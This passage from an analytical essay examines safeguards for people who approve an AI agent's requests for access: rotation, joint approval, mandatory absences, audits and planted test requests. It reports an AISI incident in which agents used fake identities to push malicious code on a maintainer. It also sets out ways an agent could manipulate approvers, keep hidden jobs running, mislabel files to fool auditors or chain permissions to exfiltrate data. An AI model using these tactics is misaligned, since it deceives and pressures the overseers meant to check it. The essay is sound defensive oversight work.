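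Emotional dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month more dependent on it, after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for compulsive use. But participants chose how long to talk, so dependence may have caused the longer conversations.

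The randomised comparisons are more reliable, and they showed small effects. Compared with people who used text, those who used the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower on emotional dependence, and those who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 lower. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much a month of use changes people compared with no use.

The link between heavy use and emotional dependence was stronger among people assigned non-personal topics, such as the history of technology, than among those who chose their own topics. An approver who discusses only invoices with an AI system therefore can't assume that the impersonal subject matter will protect her from becoming emotionally dependent on it.

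*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of change over time. The team came largely from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They altered an open model to sound warmer and more interested in a relationship, or colder and more formal. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

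| What participants reported | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | The gap stayed about the same |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 points higher | Present after one week, then stable |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
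| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher after the month | No clear effect a month after a single conversation |

Neither first contact nor length of exposure alone explains these results. Participants had formed their view of the AI as a friend or a tool by the end of the first week. Their enjoyment of the warm versions and the effect of persuasion both faded over time, while their sadness at parting increased. But most of that increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose the AI, so it doesn't show a steady build-up.

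Reliance is probably the most relevant of these measures to approvers. Participants counted as more reliant if they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used information it had given them. The warm versions raised reliance by only 2.7 points. The topic of conversation had a larger effect. People who discussed their emotions were 7.2 points more reliant after one week than people who discussed government policy, and 10.1 points more reliant after four. An approver's exchanges with a bank's payment system will mostly be closer to the policy discussions.

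People's responses also varied widely. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to like the AI less while becoming more attached to it, and that both liking and attachment fell in another 18%. In the models of rotation, all approvers are equally able to resist. If real approvers aren't, a bank could rotate out a resistant approver and bring in a susceptible one.

Participants in both trials had very little contact with AI compared with people who work with an agent. Those in the ChatGPT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole month. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Effects too small or slow to appear in these trials could still matter to people who use an agent that much.

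### Pressure on people who can say no

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get approval from a real person who had the power to refuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that the institute set for agents, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

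In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer acts as an approver by deciding which changes to accept. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

All of this happened within four days, so a long relationship with the agent could not have weakened the maintainer's judgement. The fake identities made one agent's support look like the independent opinions of several strangers. Agents in later runs also found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so a person could come to trust a name while the agent using it changed.

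One refusal is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often maintainers would refuse. AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists responded by warning about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.

The agents also worked in unusual conditions. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI could not yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

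A human attacker had already succeeded by taking much longer. XZ Utils is a set of data compression tools that many Linux computers depend on. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a diligent and useful contributor. The project eventually gave Jia Tan the right to change its code directly and then made them a maintainer. Jia Tan used this position to install a backdoor that could let an attacker send secret commands to some Linux machines through their remote login software.

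The method relied on pressure as well as trust earned through good work. According to sec.today's *Social engineering for open-source supply chain attack profit*, in the summer of 2022 three identities, including Jia Tan, pressured the project's creator, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. Duo reports that Jia Tan had submitted a first patch only that April, so the pressure began within months, long before the backdoor appeared.

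Jia Tan's record would have reassured anyone who checked it, because the earlier contributions were real. Trust learned from experience has this weakness because two years of good code is strong evidence that a contributor is competent, but much weaker evidence that they aren't waiting for the right moment to do harm. By the end, Jia Tan did not need to get a bad change past Collin. Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, told Duo that the attacker was "legitimately authorized to publish" the software. A programmer who switches on automatic approval gives an AI system the same kind of power, though usually for one session and with much less at stake.

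The case doesn't show that capture takes two years, because Collin might have given up control sooner, and similar attempts that failed may never have been discovered.

### Measuring wrongful approvals over months

The evidence best fits the mixed model, in which an approver faces some risk at first contact and more as she grows familiar with the system. The testers' failure to notice dangerous commands and the effects of a single conversation both suggest that the risk is substantial at the start. The evidence that it grows over months is weaker, consisting of a rise in automatic approval that has harmless explanations, trials that measured feelings, and one case of a patient attacker who was a human rather than an AI.

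None of these studies followed people with authority over an AI system for months and counted the harmful requests they approved. A company that uses coding agents could run such a study on its own staff. It would plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with its testers, and record who approved them. The company would need to assign staff at random to stay with one agent or move to another, or the experienced group would again contain mainly people who liked the agent. Planted requests would have to be rare, because staff who expect a test will check more carefully.

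A study of moderate size would be enough. Suppose new approvers wrongly accept 20% of planted requests and experienced ones accept 30%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 300 planted requests in each group, or one a month for six months to each of 50 people per group. In practice it would take somewhat more, since the same person tends to answer similarly each time. Some of the requests should come from an unfamiliar agent, at the same times of day as those from the familiar one, to separate the effect of trust in one agent from that of fatigue.

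## Applying the controls to people who approve an AI system's requests

Until someone runs such a study, companies have to choose safeguards without knowing how quickly their approvers become lenient. Legal scholars, legislators and auditing experts have already suggested versions of rotation, joint approval and independent review for people who oversee AI systems. They were mostly trying to solve problems other than that of an approver who answers the same system's requests all year.

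### Rotation and group decisions in Laux's principles

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, would design the oversight of AI, mainly in public bodies, on principles from democratic theory. Democracies hold regular elections and divide power among several bodies because some officials may be incompetent or dishonest. These safeguards give citizens better reason to trust their officials. Laux wrote while the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, was still a draft.

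He distinguishes overseers by when they act. A first-degree overseer can change a decision before it takes effect, like a doctor who rejects the treatment an AI system suggests. A second-degree overseer reviews decisions afterwards, like an auditor who reads a system's logs. Either may lack the skill for the job or have a reason to do it badly, such as boredom, lack of time or money.

Two of the six principles Laux proposes resemble the bankers' controls. He calls rotation "periodical mandates" and joint approval "collective decisions". Under the other four, organisations would show by testing that their overseers are competent, limit the powers of each oversight body, let people challenge decisions, and be open about how the oversight works.

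Laux wants rotation for auditors because AI developers will be able to choose their own, and an auditor who hopes for another contract may go easy on the client. He accepts that rotation can reduce expertise, so he suggests combining it with a minimum standard of competence. But he applies rotation only to second-degree overseers, and an approver is a first-degree one. His reason also doesn't apply well to approvers, since an AI system doesn't hire its approver or renew her contract. The case for rotating approvers has to rest on familiarity and dependence, for which there is much less evidence with AI systems than with Italian mayors.

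Laux argues that group decisions make it harder for one person with bad motives to get her way, which is one reason courts use juries. He also argues that a group may judge better if its members think differently enough for their errors to cancel out. But groups can also polarise or amplify one member's mistake, so he warns that they need careful rules on voting and discussion. He thinks two people are too few to improve accuracy much, and would add a third for that purpose. Adding a third approver may not help with an AI system's requests, because errors cancel out only if they have different causes, and all three approvers may be reading messages from the same system.

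### Two people for one face match

The European Union requires joint approval for one kind of AI system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Paragraph 5 of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, bars an organisation from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

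The rule does not cover law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception, because authorities in these areas are probably among the main users of such systems. The rule also does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission now says the rules for this group of systems will apply from 2 December 2027.

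The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason for the second check. It allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The second person could therefore be a colleague at the next desk, looking at the same two photographs and the same matching score. The word "separately" still helps because it seems to rule out the procedure in Schikora's experiment, in which officials saw each other's first choice and then talked until they agreed.

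For other high-risk systems, the Act relies on developers supplying the system in a form that enables its overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on the developer, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. That organisation decides how many requests a person answers in an hour and how long she stays in the post. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased person would have done. An inspector can check the dates of leave and rotation much more easily than whether an overseer is aware of the bias.

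An agent that asks for access to a company's computers probably falls outside the high-risk categories, which cover uses such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. But the argument for moving responsibility from the individual to the organisation still applies. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) makes that argument about judges, who may lack full control over the AI systems that advise them, and recommends dedicated oversight bodies. An approver is in a similar position because she cannot arrange her own stand-in or have somebody else reopen her old decisions.

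### Somebody to check the approvers

Internal auditors could do that work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that companies building the most advanced AI systems should have a team that evaluates whether their risk management works. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Board members work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them only what they want to hear.

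Schuett uses a corporate governance model with three "lines": the people who do the work, the specialists who advise and challenge them, and the internal auditors, who take no part in operations. In an AI company, the researchers who use an agent would belong to the first line and its approvers probably to the second. A separate third line matters because a captured approver's manager may benefit from the agent's results as much as the researchers do.

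An approver who notices that a colleague has stopped asking questions could also go to the auditors, since Schuett wants them to be a contact point for whistleblowers. He also says that internal audit slows decisions, that senior managers find informal ways to influence it, and that few people know both AI and auditing. When he wrote, no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit team, judging by public information.

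*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the auditors' work into audits of the model, of the systems around it, such as access controls and logs, and of how the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues expect tests of the model to go out of date fastest, because new models and new ways round their safeguards keep appearing. Access controls and logs change more slowly, which is a reason to audit the approval process. They also note that outside checks largely miss the risks of using a powerful model inside the company before its release, and an AI research agent may be such a model.

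### Who should go away?

Mandatory leave at a bank removes the person whose conduct is in doubt. But if an AI system's messages have made an approver lenient, sending her on leave doesn't remove the system, which could influence her stand-in in the same way.

An AI system can influence its approver without planning to. If a developer trains the system partly on whether people accept its requests, the training may favour whatever wording gets approval, whether or not the request is sound. A company can interrupt this influence by removing the approver, the system's memory of her, or the system itself.

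| What is absent | What it could expose | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The approver | Requests that a stand-in refuses or can't understand | The system persuades the stand-in too, or its requests wait for her return |
| The system's memory of the approver | Approvals that depended on knowing what works on her | The system infers the same things from her replies or from old files |
| The AI system | Access that nobody needs, misdescribed tasks, hidden upkeep | A program it left behind carries on, or its substitute has the same flaws |

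Two weeks away would probably do little to change the approver's own mind. If the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded at a steady rate, two weeks would remove only 8% to 16% of it. The benefit has to come from the stand-in, who may question a request that the usual approver would have approved. An approver at an AI company may also use the same model to write code all day, in which case two weeks off approvals would leave most of her contact with it unchanged, much as bank staff on leave under India's rule keep access to their e-mail.

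Withholding the system's memory of its approvers costs much less, so a company could do it permanently. It would send requests through a common queue, remove the approvers' names and delete any notes about them. The system could then no longer exploit one approver's tendency to give in near a deadline. This would not reduce the trust she already has in the system, and the memory may survive elsewhere. Agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and an agent could leave notes in ordinary project files just as easily.

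Temporarily replacing the AI system comes closest to what the Federal Reserve meant by a required absence. The company suspends the agent's access for two weeks and gives its work to people or to another AI system. Two engineers who take over a project might find a nightly job that nobody asked for copying results to a server, or learn that the task never needed the confidential data the agent had requested. Rita Crundwell kept control during her holidays by having a relative collect the post, and an agent could keep control through a short program, so the company would also have to suspend the agent's scheduled jobs, stored passwords and other copies.

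The choice of substitute also matters, because another model from the same developer may have picked up the same habits in training. A competitor's model is more independent, though it may have learned from much of the same text. People are more independent still, but they are slow, and after a year without practice they may be unable to do the work at all. The company should want to know if that has happened, because it will find it hard to refuse requests from a system it can't do without for two weeks.

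### Objections to each control

A second approver adds little if the same AI system persuades both, because both can then be wrong for the same reason. Controllers at Société Générale had this problem when they took their questions about Jérôme Kerviel's trades to Kerviel himself.

Giving the approvers different evidence reduces this common cause. One can read the system's request and its reasons, while the other sees only what access the system would gain, for how long, and the task that a member of staff originally assigned. The second approver takes any questions to that member of staff, never to the system. She will refuse some sound requests because she hasn't read the explanation, and the company has to accept this. The company can also limit how much the system may write to the first approver, since the AI systems in Hackenburg's experiments lost their advantage when they wrote at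 human length and speed.

Rotation has a weakness at the handover. The quickest way to brief a new approver on an agent that has taken thousands of actions is to give her a summary the agent wrote. She would then start with the agent's account of which permissions are routine and why her predecessor granted them. Banning summaries isn't practical, because nobody can read ten months of logs. She could instead start with her predecessor's refusals and unanswered questions, which are far fewer, and then judge 30 old requests without knowing the outcome. If she disagrees with her predecessor on a request, either she lacks some knowledge or he had grown lenient, and an auditor can find out which. If the company wants software to summarise the rest, it should use a different model that works from the original logs.

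Adding approvers also gives the system more people to try, and it can try them all in one afternoon. If each of five approvers has an independent 20% chance of accepting an improper request, a system that can submit the request to each in turn has a 67% chance of approval. If software assigns the request at random and one approver's refusal binds the others, the chance stays at 20%. The software must recognize repeat requests by the access they would give, because otherwise the system could reword a refused request and submit it as a new one.

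Newcomers are also less expert, so they are likely to ask the system itself for explanations. If terms overlap, a newcomer can ask an experienced colleague instead. She should record her own decision before asking, so that she doesn't adopt her colleague's leniency while learning from him.

Separation of duties has a different problem. Each approver may see only a harmless part of what the agent is being allowed to do. One approver lets an agent read a customer database for an analysis. Another lets it connect to a partner's server to fetch a file, and a third lets it run a job overnight. Each request is reasonable, but together they allow the agent to send customer data out of the company every night. In Laffont and Martimort's theory, a narrow view protects against collusion because no official knows what her silence is worth. Here it also keeps approvers from knowing what the agent can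 do with their combined permissions.

Software can block combinations of permissions that the company has identified in advance, such as access to customer data together with an outside connection. To catch combinations the company hasn't thought of, someone who approves no individual requests should read the full list of the agent's permissions every week. Nobody at Société Générale had the job of reading all the alerts about Kerviel's trades together.

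### A regime for five approvers

Suppose an AI company has a research agent that designs and runs experiments on new models. Fixed rules handle small actions inside a closed test environment, and people receive 40 requests for further access each working day. Thirty-six are routine, such as requests for more computing time, and the other four are serious because they involve new passwords, confidential data or connections to outside networks.

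Five people approve the requests as a part-time duty. Each serves ten months, with a new approver starting every two months, and then does no approving for the next ten. The company therefore needs ten qualified people. At any time the newest approver has served less than two months and the longest-serving more than eight, so the company can compare their decisions. Ten months is a guess, since no study has established a good term length.

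Software assigns requests to approvers at random. A routine request needs one approver, while a serious one needs two who decide separately with different evidence, and a refusal stands for 30 days unless an internal auditor reopens it. Every permission lapses after 30 days, so a mistaken approval comes up for decision again. Each approver spends about 45 minutes a day on about nine decisions. That should limit fatigue, because Anthropic's testers refused the fewest dangerous commands after 50 or more requests in a session.

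Once each term, on a random date, an approver learns in the morning that she is off approvals for the next two weeks. The other four approvers take her share. Meanwhile, an internal auditor re-reads about 96 serious requests that she approved or refused in the previous three months, along with 60 of her roughly 430 routine decisions.

The auditor works from records the agent cannot write. A separate logging system records the agent's commands, the files it opened and the connections it made, and the agent has no password for that system. Staff keep their own copies of the tasks they assigned. The auditor can then compare what the agent did with what somebody asked it to do, without relying on the agent's explanation of either. The agent could still deceive the auditor, because it may have chosen the names that appear in the records. A file called "test data" could hold customer records, so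 the auditor has to open it to check.

Every month, the company also plants one harmless imitation of a dangerous request among those each approver reviews. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The planted requests test whether the approvers refuse, while a checklist would confirm only that there are five approvers and that each took her mandatory leave.

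With so few people, these tests can reveal only a severe problem. Each approver receives ten planted requests in a term. Someone who normally accepts 20% of them has less than a 1% chance of accepting six or more, so accepting that many would justify an inquiry. The tests would not detect a rise from 20% to 30%.

### What the regime would catch

Suppose one of the five now approves everything the agent asks for, while the other four each wrongly accept 20% of improper requests, independently. If she were the company's only approver, an improper request would certainly succeed. If one of the five were chosen at random, it would succeed 36% of the time, and if two were chosen and both had to approve, about 10% of the time. If the agent's arguments affected the other four in exactly the same way, so that they all accepted the same 20% of requests, an improper request would succeed 20% of the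 time with two approvers. In this example, giving approvers separate evidence so that their errors are independent therefore roughly halves the risk.

The agent can try again, though. If it makes a new improper request every month for ten months and the lenient approver stays throughout, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. The regime helps much more if the company investigates the first refusal, which has a 90% chance of coming with the first request. If the company only records the refusal, the agent can keep making requests until one reaches a more favourable pair of approvers.

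The auditor's review would catch some of the improper approvals that get through. Suppose she recognises half of those she reads. If there is only one serious improper approval, she has a 50% chance of finding it. Improper routine approvals are harder to find because she reads only a sample of the routine decisions. If four of the absent approver's routine decisions were improper, she would have about a 25% chance of finding at least one.

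Once a year, two engineers also take over one of the agent's projects for two weeks. They would probably notice hidden work that needs frequent attention, but they could easily miss a permission the agent has obtained but not yet used. The weekly reading of the permissions list is a better defence against that.

The extra work comes to nearly half a full-time post, on rough assumptions about how long each task takes.

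| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| One approval for every request, which the company needs anyway | 672 |
| A second approval for serious requests | 240 |
| Auditor's review during six absences | 222 |
| Two engineers replacing the agent on one project | 160 |
| Training six new approvers | 120 |
| Weekly reading of the permissions list | 100 |
| Planted requests | 60 |

Delays and lost output probably burden the company more than the hours do. Agents can work all night, but a serious request made at midnight would wait until two approvers arrived in the morning. The company also loses some of the agent's output during the replacement.

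Finding ten qualified people may be even harder. A small company could shorten the time between terms, or keep good approvers in their roles and have the auditor examine more of their decisions, as India's central bank requires when a bank fails to rotate staff. In this example I would drop rotation before dropping the second approval, because rotation needs the most people and only helps if approvers are captured slowly.

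### When two weeks is too long

A control that operates once in ten months can do little about harm that takes days. In the example, there is only about a 2% chance that an approver's two-week absence starts in any particular week, and about the same chance that her term ends that week. An agent in AISI's tests created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer within four days.

Familiarity may build up faster with an AI system. If the head of buildings sends his approver one invoice a week, she sees about 300 in six years. An approver of the AI system's requests in the example makes 300 decisions in about seven weeks. A ten-month term is far too long if trust grows with the number of dealings, but it may be reasonable if trust grows with time. Nobody has measured which is true for AI systems, and the company can't avoid the problem by setting monthly terms, because each new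 approver brings the risk of capture at first contact.

The system changes during the term too. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a ten-month term could span nearly three such intervals. By the end, an approver may trust the current system because a less capable one had a good record. A company could cancel the agent's permissions at every major release and require it to request them again.

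Some harms need only one approval. If an AI agent gets permission to send an unreleased model's files outside the company, nobody can recover every copy afterwards. A stand-in who discovers the approval a month later can only help the company discipline somebody or repair its rules. Leave and rotation could have prevented the transfer only if they had put a different person in the post on the day of the request.

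Only controls that the company set up before the request arrived can help. Two approvers with separate evidence can stop the request when it arrives. The company can also deny all five approvers the power to grant some permissions, including access to the logging system and the backups, so that persuading an approver would not secure them. Tirole's case for impersonal rules is strongest here, because a good argument does not affect a rule with no exceptions.

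If every deletion or outside transfer must wait 48 hours, an auditor has time to read the request before it is carried out, provided that somebody has assigned her to do it. The delay probably won't change the mind of the approver who agreed, because persuasion takes months to fade.

Delay is harmful in real emergencies, but an AI system could describe an ordinary request as an emergency. For example, it might report an attack on the company's computers and ask for wider access to stop it. The company can prepare by deciding in advance what its approvers may do immediately. They could disconnect a machine or stop the system, but an emergency would never entitle the system to more access.

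Separation of duties becomes less effective if the system improves faster than the people who check it. Two approvers may have different managers, different evidence and no history with the agent, and still both fail to understand what a piece of code would do. Both checks then fail for the same reason, as they could when the agent persuaded both approvers. The company would need a rule that approvers refuse any request whose effects neither of them can explain, which would also block some safe experiments.
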